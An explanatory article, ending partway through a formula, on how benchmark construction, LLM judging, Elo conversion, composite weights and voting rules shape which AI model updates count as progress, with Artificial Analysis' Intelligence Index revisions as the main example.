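# How the Design of Evaluation Metrics Decides Which AI Model Improvements Count as Progress

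## The steps from a model's answers to a claim of progress

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Companies that build language models (programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text, code and files on request) use benchmarks to compare their models with rivals' models and each new release with the last. Hardt (2025) describes the basic method in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* as holding back some test data, ranking the models on it and letting their builders compete. The published ranking is called a leaderboard, and the single figure used to order it is the benchmark's headline metric.

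An update to a model rarely improves everything. It may make the model better at finding facts in long documents, no better at arithmetic and slightly worse at page layout. Whether the update counts as progress depends on decisions made by the people who built the test, few of which are reported alongside the score. For each decision, we can ask whether a given change in the model would raise the score, and by how much.

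### One task, from brief to verdict

AA-Briefcase, a benchmark that the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched in June 2026, is a useful example because the firm documents its method and has released a sample project. The benchmark is meant to measure how well a model with tools, working alone, can carry out the multi-week projects that analysts and product managers do. Nobody can observe that ability directly, so the designer has to choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. This choice already determines much of what counts as an improvement. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), models complete each task in an independent run, without their own earlier submissions. An update that made a model better at building on its own work from the week before would therefore not change the score, although most people would think that skill central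 to a long project.

The next step is choosing the tasks. Experts in data science, product management and corporate strategy wrote AA-Briefcase's 91 tasks, which span four projects. Each task comes with hundreds of input files. At launch, the stronger models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the instructions and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. So an update that makes a model better at searching messy folders could raise the score substantially, while one that improves translation could barely raise it.

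The first task in the public sample, Artificial Analysis' *AA Briefcase Lite*, which does not count towards official results, is to write a one-page overview of New Zealand's egg market. The source files, which include interviews with an industry expert, office chat messages and a broker's email, conflict. A draft in the chat puts the market share of one producer, Aurora Eggs, at 15%, but the expert puts it at 18% in a later interview.

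The designer must also decide what counts as the model's answer. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* counts only the files that the model submits after at most 500 steps in a sandbox, with no internet access and nobody to consult. An update that taught the model to ask the client a sensible question before starting would therefore not raise the model's score.

The next step is the scoring rule. A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, that someone uses to score an open-ended answer. The rubric for the egg overview has 11 pass/fail checks. One of them passes only if the page gives Aurora a share of 17–19%, ranks it second among producers, shows that it is privately owned and relies on the later figure instead of the draft. A model that improved from meeting none of these four conditions to meeting three would get no credit on this check until it also met the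 fourth, when it would get full credit.

A second language model, the judge, applies the rubric. Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three judges from different companies, partly to limit any bias towards related models. It draws one judge for each verdict, and a given check always goes to the same judge. The judge receives the task, the criterion and the submission, but never the source files, and is instructed to accept citations that are present, specific and well formed. This simplification is reasonable, but an update that stopped a model from inventing plausible footnotes would earn no credit for doing so unless one of the checks covered the invented fact.

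### From verdicts to a single number

A judge also compares two models' pages for the egg overview side by side, picking the one with the better analysis and, in a separate comparison, the one with the better presentation. Elo ratings, a method from chess, turn these wins into scores. Each competitor has a rating, the gap between two ratings predicts how often one will beat the other, and a fitting procedure finds the ratings that best match the recorded results. On the conventional scale, a competitor who leads by d points is expected to win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of its games, which is 64% for a lead of 100 points and 91% for a lead of 400. Only the gaps matter, so the designer has to fix one rating. Artificial Analysis sets OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at medium reasoning effort, to 1000. Its current fitting procedure also allows for judges who sometimes pick the wrong page.

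A pairwise comparison records which page was better but not by how much. Suppose one update makes every page slightly tidier, and the new model beats the old one 95% of the time. Another update makes a third of the pages far better and leaves the rest unchanged, so the new model wins that third and half of the rest, for a win rate of 67%. The first update raises the model's Elo rating by about 510 points and the second by about 120, though a client might well prefer the second.

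A component score is the result on one test before it is combined with others. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis converts rubric results into Elo through synthetic head-to-head matches, merges them with the ratings for analysis and presentation, and reports the total as the headline metric. The total can hide a decline in one component. On September 9, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found a gain of about 90 points on AA-Briefcase. Rubric scores and analysis had improved a good deal, but presentation had got worse, and GPT-5.6 Sol still led all other models on presentation.

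A composite score combines several component scores into one number. The firm's composite, the Intelligence Index, is a weighted average of nine tests. In version 5.0.1, AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, so a gain of 90 Elo points on that test adds about 0.7 points to the index, which runs to 100. The weight was a choice, and a different weight would have made the same improvement look larger or smaller.

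### Comparing two releases

The last step compares one release with another, and comparisons of the same two models have given different results. OODA Loop's early summary, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, said the new model performed similarly to GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index. It added AA-Briefcase and a test on long PDF documents, dropped a science test, shifted weight towards private test sets and corrected some answer keys. After the revision, GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by four points, and in the September 9 comparison it led by six.

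The firm revised the index because it wanted harder and more realistic tasks, and it may have been right that the older version missed real gains. Still, a reader who saw only "four points better" could not tell how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the revision. For this reason, Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of model designs, stores the version and date with every index score. He adds that a difference in scores cannot identify its cause, since training data, reasoning settings and computing time during use all affect the result.

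A model's reasoning setting alone can affect its score about as much as an update does. In early December 2026, the leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* page listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 1781 with maximum effort and 1676 with high effort. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 1669 with maximum effort. The new model therefore leads by 112 points when both use maximum effort, but by only seven when it uses high effort and the old one uses maximum, a difference smaller than the margin of error on either score.

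### Validity and reliability

Like AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's GDPval-AA tests office work by having models produce professional documents. On this test, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol in the same September comparison. Artificial Analysis noticed that Astra took far fewer steps per task, 24 against Sol's 45. The update therefore counts as a gain of 90 points or a loss of 45 in knowledge work, depending on which of the two similarly labeled tests is used.

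This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a score measures the ability it is named after. Reliability is a separate property, which is whether repeated measurements agree. A test of "reasoning" that actually tracked vocabulary might be highly reliable, ranking the same models in the same order every time, without measuring reasoning. The margins of roughly ten points on the AA-Briefcase leaderboard concern reliability, since they would be just as narrow if the test measured something else.

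Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, use a thermometer to explain the gap between a score and a measurement. The height of the mercury is only a score, but people trust it as a measurement of temperature because they understand how heat expands mercury. For most language-model benchmarks, nobody has a comparable account of how the ability being tested produces the score.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. Just over half, 53.4%, presented any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The first figure is, if anything, too high, because an author's argument that the design captured users' intentions could count as evidence. The sample also leaves out benchmarks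 that companies publish without peer review, such as AA-Briefcase, so the shares may not hold for the tests cited in release announcements.

A more direct check is whether tests with the same label rank models alike. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found some that appear to be mislabelled. BBQ, for example, is a test of social bias. A typical item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say, but a model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests. A developer could therefore report an update that improved reasoning but not bias as a reduction in bias.

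In the same study, tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tended to rank models alike when they shared a score format (multiple choice, exact matching of a written answer, or a judge). Sharing a format predicted similar rankings better than sharing an ability label, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138. When Desai and colleagues separated judge-scored tests from all the rest, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the label no longer predicted similarity. The exact coefficients should be treated with some caution, because the labels are broad and the study did not control for the general ability that raises a strong model's score on nearly every test. Even so, the result gives strong reason to think that the scoring method affects how models rank.

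Their data also illustrate unreliability. On ten benchmarks, their model rankings agreed fairly well with those from HELM, an older large-scale evaluation project, with a mean rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would be perfect agreement). On four others, where models wrote answers freely and the scoring program required an exact match, the correlation was 0.25. This is probably because HELM showed the models worked examples first and the new study did not, which changed how they formatted their answers. Only three models appeared in both datasets, so these correlations are coarse. But a model that learns to write "B" instead of "The answer is B" can score higher on an exact-match test without knowing anything more.

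### When a test stops separating models

Even a valid and reliable test can become saturated, meaning that leading models score so high that the test no longer separates them. Real improvements then produce little or no gain in score. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a test as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that the test seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls the test stagnant. For example, five models that all score about 30% have not mastered the test, and a new training method may still separate them.

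Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 benchmarks and rated saturation as high or very high on 29. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth model with the noise expected from a test of that size, so in practice it also picks up stagnation. The formula estimates noise cautiously. It replaces the number of questions with its square root to keep a few enormous tests from dominating, so it treats a test of 1,000 questions as if it had about 32. If the first model scores 92.5% on such a test and the fifth scores 87.5%, the index is about 0.64 out of 1, whereas using the full number of questions would put it at practically zero. When the researchers used the full number for all the benchmarks, their order hardly changed, but only 18.3% stayed in the same category. The ranking by saturation therefore depends less on this choice than the count of 29 does.

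Saturation may be good news if the test was valid and the models have mastered the task, but either way it makes releases harder to compare. Artificial Analysis dropped the science test GPQA Diamond on September 4, saying that models had saturated it. The test has 198 questions, on which experts with doctorates score about 65%.

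## How the weights in a composite score trade one ability against another

Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions, a weight of 6% in version 4.1 of its Intelligence Index, released in June 2026. When the firm dropped the test in September, that 6% went to other abilities, and getting better at such questions no longer raised a model's index score. Anyone who designs a composite score has to shift weight between abilities in this way.

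Suppose a composite has n component scores, x₁ to xₙ, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The designer gives each one a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The simplest aggregation rule, and the one behind the Intelligence Index, is the weighted mean:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If an update changes each component score by Δxᵢ, which may be negative, the composite changes by

ΔS = w₁Δx₁ + w₂Δx₂ + … + wₙΔxₙ

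An update counts as progress when the weighted sum of its changes in ability scores is positive. The ratio of two weights is therefore an exchange rate between the two abilities. If coding has a weight of 30% and factual knowledge 10%, a gain of one point in coding makes up for a loss of three points in knowledge.

A developer using a composite of just those two abilities might have to choose between two updates. Update A raises the coding score by 10 points and lowers the knowledge score by 5. Update B raises coding by 2 and knowledge by 4. With equal weights, A adds 2.5 points to the composite and B adds 3, so B looks better. If coding has weight w and knowledge 1 − w, A adds 15w − 5 and B adds 4 − 2w. The two are equal at w = 9/17, or about 0.53, and A wins above that, so moving three percentage points of weight from knowledge to coding reverses the developer's choice.

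Update A counts as a decline if coding's weight is below one third. Update B counts as progress under any weights because it improves both abilities. The weights determine whether an update counts as progress only when it improves some abilities and worsens others, as most updates do.

Readers also can't tell from a total how a model scored in each category. Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 with an index score of 26.0, made up of about 41 in knowledge work, 19 in coding, 13 in science and 32 in general knowledge and reasoning. A model that scored 26 in all four categories would have the same total but suit quite different users.

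### Why a weight of 15% may have less influence than one of 10%

How much a test affects the composite score depends on both its published weight and normalisation, the conversion of component scores to a common scale before the designer combines them.

AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15% in version 5.0.1 of the index, and no test has a larger weight. Its score is an Elo rating, which has no natural maximum, so Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2000. A gain of 100 Elo points therefore becomes 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and with a weight of 15% it adds 0.75 points to the index. Adding the same 0.75 points would take a gain of 7.5 percentage points in accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall whose accuracy score has a weight of 10%, or about five more of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models do technical work by typing commands. If the firm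 divided by 1000 instead, each Elo point would count twice as much, although the published weight would still be 15%.

The same arithmetic gives the improvement that each test requires for one more index point.

| Component | Weight | Change that adds one index point |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 15% | 133 Elo points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | 15% | 6.7 percentage points |
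| Terminal-Bench-Science (research workflows) | 15% | about 5 of 70 tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (technical work) | 10% | about 7 of 66 tasks |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (research physics) | 10% | 4 of 40 problems |
| HLE-Diamond (difficult exam questions) | 10% | 100 of 1,000 questions |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | 300 of 3,000 questions |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 5% | 20 percentage points |
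| AutomationBench-AA (workflows across business apps) | 5% | 20 percentage points |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | 20 of 100 tasks |

Solving four more physics problems adds as much to the composite score as answering 300 more factual questions. That may be right, since the physics problems are research-level, but a reader would not guess it from seeing that both tests have a weight of 10%.

The conversion also counts any rating below 500 as 0 and any rating above 2500 as 1, so improvements outside that range add nothing. No model on the December leaderboard is near the upper limit; Claude Fable 5.2, rated 1781, earns 9.6 of the 15 available points. The firm says it may change the reference values as models improve, which would again change how much an Elo point adds to the index score. It also freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index, so, as Raschka notes, the model's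 public leaderboard rating can later change while its index score stays the same.

If the scores on individual tests have no upper limit, one test can outweigh all the others in a composite score. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in research on game-playing programs, where researchers often measure success on 46 Atari games as a multiple of a human player's score. In a few games, such as Atlantis, programs score orders of magnitude higher than people. A program that scored 100 times the human level in one game and matched people in the other 45 would average more than three times human level. Many researchers therefore now report the median, which a single extreme game barely affects.

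A test's influence on the ranking also depends on how widely the models' scores on it are spread. One standard measure of this influence is the test's share of the variance in the composite, wᵢCov(xᵢ, S)/Var(S), where wᵢ is the test's weight, xᵢ is a model's score on it and S is the composite score. Suppose two uncorrelated tests each have a weight of 50%, and models' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points on the first and 10 on the second. The second test then accounts for 96% of the variance. Models' scores barely differ on a saturated test, so it hardly affects the ranking even though its weight still counts towards the 100%.

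In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on version 4.3 of the index and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47. Artificial Analysis put Astra 19.2 percentage points ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has a weight of 10% and so supplied 1.9 points of the overall lead. Astra also led by about 85 Elo points on AA-Briefcase, which has a weight of 15%, but this supplied only about 0.6 points on the current conversion. Terminal-Bench contributed about three times as much despite its smaller weight, because the two models differed more on it.

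Dehghani and colleagues point out that an ordinary average implicitly gives more weight to difficult tests, because models can gain more points where scores are still low. They suggest the geometric mean as one remedy. It treats equal proportional gains alike, so going from 40 to 80 counts the same as going from 10 to 20. But it introduces another hidden weight, because each point counts for more on a model's weaker tests. For a model that scores 80 on one test and 10 on the other, five more points on the stronger test raise the geometric mean from 28.3 to 29.2, while five more on the weaker test raise it to 34.6. A developer who wanted to raise this score would work on the model's worst subject, which may not be what users need.

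### The same tests with different weights

Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for particular professions, built largely from the tests in its main index. It sets the weights by how often each capability appears in a field's real tasks, using a classification of work activities. AutomationBench-AA makes up 5% of the legal index and 35% of the strategy and operations index. Non-hallucination, which measures how often a model declines to answer instead of guessing wrongly, makes up 15% of the legal index and 5% of the strategy and operations index.

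An update that raises a model's AutomationBench-AA score by 10 points and lowers its non-hallucination score by 10 would lower the legal index by 1 point and raise the strategy and operations index by 3. It would leave the main index unchanged, because both components have a weight of 5% there. This assumes that each score changes by the same amount in every field, since the professional indexes use the parts of some tests that concern their own subject. The same update can therefore count as a decline, an improvement or neither, even if everyone agrees on what the model can do.

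Weighting by frequency is a reasonable way to make the choice less arbitrary, but frequency doesn't always match importance. A lawyer may rarely rely on an invented court case, yet a single instance could cause far more harm than a hundred clumsy summaries. A designer who considered the harm errors do might well weight non-hallucination above 15%.

The main index has also changed how much weight it gives accuracy relative to avoiding hallucination. When version 4.0 came out in January 2026, accuracy and hallucination on AA-Omniscience had weights of 6.25% each, VentureBeat reported. In version 4.1, the version in use in June, the weights were 8% and 4%, and they are now 10% and 5%. If an update made a model guess more, raising its accuracy by 4 points and lowering its non-hallucination score by 6, the index would have fallen by about 0.13 points under the January weights but risen by 0.08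 under the June weights. The amounts are small, but a developer training a model to raise the index would have had a reason to discourage guessing in spring that no longer applied by summer.

### The Intelligence Index from version 3.0 to 5.0.1

The table below covers 14 months of the index, based on the version history that Artificial Analysis keeps with its methodology. It omits minor releases.

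| Version | Main changes in the tests | Weights by category |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, September 2025 | Added Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench Telecom (customer support) | — |
| 4.0, January 2026 | Added GDPval-AA (office work), AA-Omniscience and CritPt; dropped MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice knowledge), LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles) and AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Agents, coding, science and general, 25% each |
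| 4.1, June 2026 | New versions of GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench and the customer support test; dropped IFBench (following instructions) | Agents 34%, coding 24%, science 24%, general 18% |
| 4.2, September 2026 | Added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf; dropped GPQA Diamond | Agents 30%, coding 20%, science 20%, general 30% |
| 4.3, September 2026 | Moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0; replaced the customer support test with AutomationBench-AA | Unchanged |
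| 5.0, October 2026 | Added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science; dropped GDPval-AA, SciCode (scientific programming) and AA-LCR (long documents); revised three other tests | Knowledge work, coding, science and general, 25% each |
| 5.0.1, November 2026 | Same tests, with CritPt v2 regraded | Unchanged |

The category weights can mislead because the firm moved tests between categories. In the October revision, office work fell from 40% of the index to 25%, counting the same kinds of test before and after. The category weights show a smaller cut, because the agents category, at 30%, became knowledge work, at 25%. The 30% excludes GDP.pdf, which was in the general category with a weight of 10% and moved into knowledge work with a weight of 5%.

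The same models scored very differently across these revisions. Aigazine reported scores of 73 for both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 on version 3.0, and 70 for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a...* reported 50 for GPT-5.2, 49 for Opus 4.5 and 48 for Gemini 3 Pro on version 4.0. Artificial Analysis intended the drop of more than 20 points because it wanted harder tests. The order also changed, with Gemini 3 Pro going from three points ahead of Opus 4.5 to one point behind it.

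The gaps between models also changed. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-5.5 three points above the best models from Anthropic and Google. Google's was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had scored 57 in The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Two months later, on version 4.1 of the index, GPT-5.5 scored 55 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 46, so the lead had grown from three points to nine.

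The September revisions lowered scores again, some more than others. Claude Opus 5 led the index with 63 in August, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and scored 51 on version 4.3. Claude Fable 5 fell from 60 in June to 50, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a cheaper model, fell from 42 to 26. GPT-5.6 Sol was within one point of Fable 5 in July (Artificial Analysis, 2026) but three points behind it on version 4.3. In August the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that one release of DeepSeek V4 Pro led GPT-5.6 Luna by 53 to 52. On version 4.3 it trailed by 36 to 38. A customer who had chosen between those two models by index score would have had reason to switch within a month.

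With version 5.0, some scores rose rather than fell. GPT-6 Astra went from 53 to 57, and Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58. The leader's margin over the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) widened from 3 points to 12.

### What caused these shifts

In most revisions the firm changed the tests and weights together, so this history is weak evidence of the power of weights. To credit a shift to the weights alone, one would need the component scores to recalculate the old index with the new weights, or the new index with the old weights.

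Version 4.3 comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the firm replaced two tests, which together had 15% of the weight, and kept all the weights the same. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol grew from four points to six, and Astra tied Claude Fable 5.1, which had been ahead on version 4.2. Those changes came from the tests, apart from rounding and a minor fix to how models receive the images in GDP.pdf. The August revision, another useful case, mainly replaced the judges on three tests and updated a fourth test. Most models moved by less than a point, though one gained 2.7.

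Published component scores sometimes let us isolate the effect of a weight. On GDP.pdf, Astra scored 33.2% and Sol 28.2%. The October revision halved the test's weight from 10% to 5%, which by itself would have reduced Astra's lead by 0.25 points. That is small compared with the two-point change from swapping tests in September, though one example isn't enough to show that weights generally matter less.

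A rougher calculation can help explain why the open-weight gap widened in October. One possible cause is the removal of GDPval-AA, on which the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was practically tied with Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* lists them at 1856 and 1866, well within the margins of error. Suppose that the earlier three-point gap was between these two models. If they were level on a test with 10% of the weight, they must have differed by an average of 3.3 points on the other 90%. Removing GDPval-AA and sharing out its weight in proportion would therefore have widened the gap from 3 points to only about 3.3. Nearly all of the increase must have come from the other changes, such as the new tests and the larger weights for coding and science, which would have a greater effect if the models were far apart on those tests.

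Artificial Analysis recognises that scores from different versions are not comparable. Alongside version 5.0, it launched a separate Progress Index to track capability over time on one continuous scale.

### Choosing tests as an extreme form of weighting

Leaving a test out of a composite score gives it a weight of zero. Dehghani and colleagues measured how much this can matter using SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of English comprehension that was a standard measure of progress around 2020. They took the scores of about 55 models and recalculated the average for different combinations of tests. Across the 70 possible combinations of four tests, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different rankings of the top three places.

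This is an old result about models far weaker than today's, and it probably overstates how sensitive a composite is to ordinary reweighting, because dropping half the tests is a drastic change. Many of the models were also variations on one design, and models with similar scores change places easily. The count of six doesn't show how often each model won, so one of them may have come first in most of the 70 cases. Even so, the developers of each of those six models could have chosen four respectable tests and truthfully reported the best average score.

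Image tasks showed the same pattern. The researchers ranked 32 models on each of 19 tasks and compared each ranking with the ranking by overall score, using a correlation that is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation averaged about 0.60 and was negative for some tasks. On those tasks, models with better overall scores tended to do worse, so choosing models by overall score would have tended to reduce performance.

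### Near-duplicate tests

A designer can unintentionally give an ability extra weight by including several tests of it. If the composite used to compare updates A and B now contains two almost identical coding tests and one knowledge test, and the designer still weights every test equally, coding has two thirds of the total weight, well above the threshold of 9/17. Update A then adds 5 points to the composite and beats update B, which adds about 2.7.

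Real composites contain such overlaps. Dehghani and colleagues point out that two tasks in the image set, counting objects and judging their distance, use the same pictures, so that kind of picture counts twice. They also note that most tasks in GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, require a model to relate two pieces of text, which suited the model designs then becoming dominant.

The current Intelligence Index may have overlaps of its own. Half the questions in HLE-Diamond test knowledge, so an update that improved factual recall could raise components worth 15% of the index, not just the 10% assigned to AA-Omniscience accuracy. Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science both have models work through a terminal, and together they make up 25% of the index. If skill with a terminal accounts for much of the difference between models on both, it has more influence than the benchmarks' placement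 in two separate categories suggests. The size of this effect depends on how closely the scores move together, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) propose a general correction. The designer first chooses a measure of distance between tests, so that similar tests are close together. A function then assigns the weights so that near-duplicates, or clones, share some of theirs. In the three-test example, the natural result is 25% for each coding test and 50% for knowledge. This returns coding as a whole to half the weight, so update B again has the higher composite score.

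The function must give every test some weight, give equal weights to tests in symmetrical positions, and give nearly equal weights to nearly identical tests. A small change to a test, such as adding a few questions, must not change the weights much. When a designer adds a clone of a test, the weights of tests far from it must stay almost the same. This last condition prevents a company that is good at coding from taking much weight away from the knowledge test by submitting ten more coding tests.

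A stricter rule would always give a group of clones exactly the weight that a single test in their place would have, but Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that this rule is incompatible with the other conditions. Suppose a knowledge test is far from three coding tests that are close together. If the coding tests are equally far from each other, symmetry gives each a sixth of the weight. But if two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, the strict rule treats those two as one test, so the third gets a quarter of the weight and the other two get an eighth each. Both arrangements are possible however similar the three coding tests are, so the strict rule would give almost identical tests weights of a quarter and an eighth. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore drop the strict rule but keep the protection for distant tests. They prove that functions satisfying the remaining conditions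 exist when the distances are straight-line distances in a space with any number of dimensions.

The weak point of clone-robust weighting is the distance measure, which Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave to the designer. They cite two GLUE tasks as similar, one on whether a sentence is grammatical and the other on whether a film review is positive. These tasks test different abilities but have much the same format, since each asks for a label for a short text. A designer could instead infer the distances from models' scores, treating two tests as close if they rank models alike. But Desai and colleagues found that tests with the same scoring format tend to rank models alike whatever ability they are supposed to measure, so this approach might reduce the weight of two quite different abilities because the same kind of judge scored both. Clone-robust weighting replaces a choice of weights with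 a choice of distances, which is still an improvement because the designer has to state the choice once and cannot then adjust it test by test.

### The case for composites

There are two good reasons to keep composite scores, even though one could argue that developers should publish only component scores and let readers draw their own conclusions.

A composite score is usually less noisy than the tests it combines. A model that passes 60% of 66 tasks has a standard error of about six percentage points if we treat the tasks as a random sample and run each once. At a weight of 10%, that error adds only 0.6 points to the composite's error. If every component of the current Artificial Analysis index had the same standard error and the errors were independent, the total's error would be about a third of a single component's. VentureBeat reported in January that the company put the index's 95%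 confidence interval at less than ±1%, based on more than ten repeated runs of some models. But averaging cannot remove errors that several tests share, such as the bias of a judge that scores more than one of them, and repeated runs do not capture the effect of choosing different tests. The history of the index suggests that the uncertainty from the choice of tests is much larger than one point.

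Second, a fixed composite prevents cherry-picking. There are 126 ways to choose four tests from nine, and a company that chooses its own can nearly always find a flattering set. Dehghani and colleagues describe this problem in research on recommender systems, where no standard set of tests exists and researchers can choose tests that suit their models. An outside organisation that commits to its tests and weights in advance takes that choice away from developers.

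The publisher of a composite index is also free to choose its weights, however, and the timing of a revision can favour one AI company over another. Artificial Analysis said in September that it had held back changes to keep its index stable through recent major launches. It then made two revisions within days of each other, and after the second, GPT-6 Astra was level with the model that had been ahead of it. Nothing suggests that the firm aimed for this result; both revisions brought forward parts of version 5.0, which it had been planning for months. But committing to weights in advance restrains a publisher only for as long as it keeps them. Publishing the component scores with every version helps, because readers can then apply last month's weights, or their own, wherever the tests have stayed the same.

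## Combining tests by ranks, votes and estimated ability

Averaging treats a point on one test as comparable with a point on another, so the designer has to normalise the scores first. The designer can avoid this by recording only the order of the models on each test. Each test then works like a ballot that ranks candidates, and the designer needs a voting rule to combine the rankings into one. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, call benchmarks that average scores cardinal and those that combine rankings ordinal.

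### Three voting rules

HELM ranks models by mean win rate, the share of a model's comparisons with other models that it wins across all the tests. The Borda count gives a model one point on each test for every model it beats, and ranks models by their total points. When every model has taken every test, the Borda total is the mean win rate multiplied by a constant, so the two rules give the same ranking, as Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues note in *Beyond Arrow* (2026). Pairwise majority compares two models at a time and puts ahead whichever model scores higher on more tests.

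These rules can choose a different winner from the average, as in this invented example.

| | Coding | Mathematics | Facts | Mean score | Mean win rate | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 60 | 70.0 | 67% | 4 |
| Model B | 62 | 63 | 64 | 63.0 | 83% | 5 |
| Model C | 50 | 55 | 58 | 54.3 | 0% | 0 |

Model A has the highest mean because it is 28 points ahead in coding. Model B comes first under all three voting rules because it beats A on two of the three tests, by 3 points and 4 points.

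The rules also reward different updates. Raising A's coding score to 100 would add 3.3 points to its mean but nothing to its win rate, because A already leads in coding. If C gained 11 points in coding, 4 in mathematics and 1 in facts, its mean would rise by 5.3, but its win rate would stay at zero because it would not overtake another model on any test. If A gained 5 points in facts, its mean would rise by only 1.7, but it would pass B on that test and take first place under every rule. A developer seeking a better rank would therefore work on the tests where a rival is narrowly ahead.

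Pairwise majority leaves out even more information. If B overtook A in coding as well, B's win rate would rise from 83% to 100%, but the majority ranking would not change, because B already beats A on most tests.

Combining tests by rank also requires a choice of weights. Giving each test one vote weights them all equally, so two near-identical coding tests still get two votes. A saturated test hardly affects an average, but it may gain influence when ranks are used, because the models' order on it counts as much as their order on any other test, even if that order is mostly noise.

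*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin et al., 2022) proposed replacing the mean with rules from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, partly because ranking by averages may have created an illusion of progress. Rank-based rules, by contrast, may give no credit for real progress.

### Arrow's theorem

Zhang and Hardt illustrate another problem with rank-based rules. Their example starts with nine tests and three models, here called P, Q and R. A fourth model, S, then joins the leaderboard.

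| Number of tests | Order before | Order after S joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

Before S joins, P and Q tie for first place with 10 wins each. Afterwards Q has 19 wins and P has 16 (the paper prints 17, a slip that doesn't affect the order). Q moves ahead because it beats S on all nine tests, while P beats S on only six. The order of P and Q on each test hasn't changed, so a developer's model could lose first place just because a third company released a model.

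Gordienko and colleagues found this in real data when they ranked models by their average rank on accuracy, speed and brevity. On a test of high-school world history, adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from two places above GPT-3.5 to one place below it, although Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 models already in the ranking. They found similar reversals in 44 of 57 subjects.

Pairwise majority avoids this problem because the comparison between P and Q involves no other model. In the nine-test example, however, it produces no ranking, because P beats Q on six tests, Q beats R on seven, and R beats P on five. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the French mathematician who described it in 1785.

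The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every rule for combining rankings has some such defect. If there are at least three models and more than one test, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It gives a complete and consistent ranking, whatever order the models have on each test.
- A model that is ahead of another on every test is ahead of it overall.
- The overall order of two models depends only on their order on each test, and not on how any other model did.
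- No single test decides the overall ranking regardless of the others.

The designer of an ordinal benchmark therefore has to give up at least one condition. Mean win rate violates the third, and pairwise majority violates the first. The theorem shows only that no rule meets every condition for all possible sets of results, so a particular ordinal leaderboard may still be consistent and stable.

The theorem doesn't apply to averages because they use the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Adding a model doesn't change the other models' averages, provided that the component scores don't depend on which other models are being compared. Elo ratings do depend on this, so when Artificial Analysis freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating for its index, it also prevents models added later from changing that model's index score.

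### Diversity and stability

To find out how much such problems matter in practice, Zhang and Hardt measured two properties of existing benchmarks. The first, diversity, is how much the models' order varies from test to test. It is 0 if every test gives the same ranking and 1 if the rankings are as unrelated as random ones. For n tests and m models, it equals 1 − 12Σ/(n²(m³ − m)), where Σ is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank across the tests and the average total.

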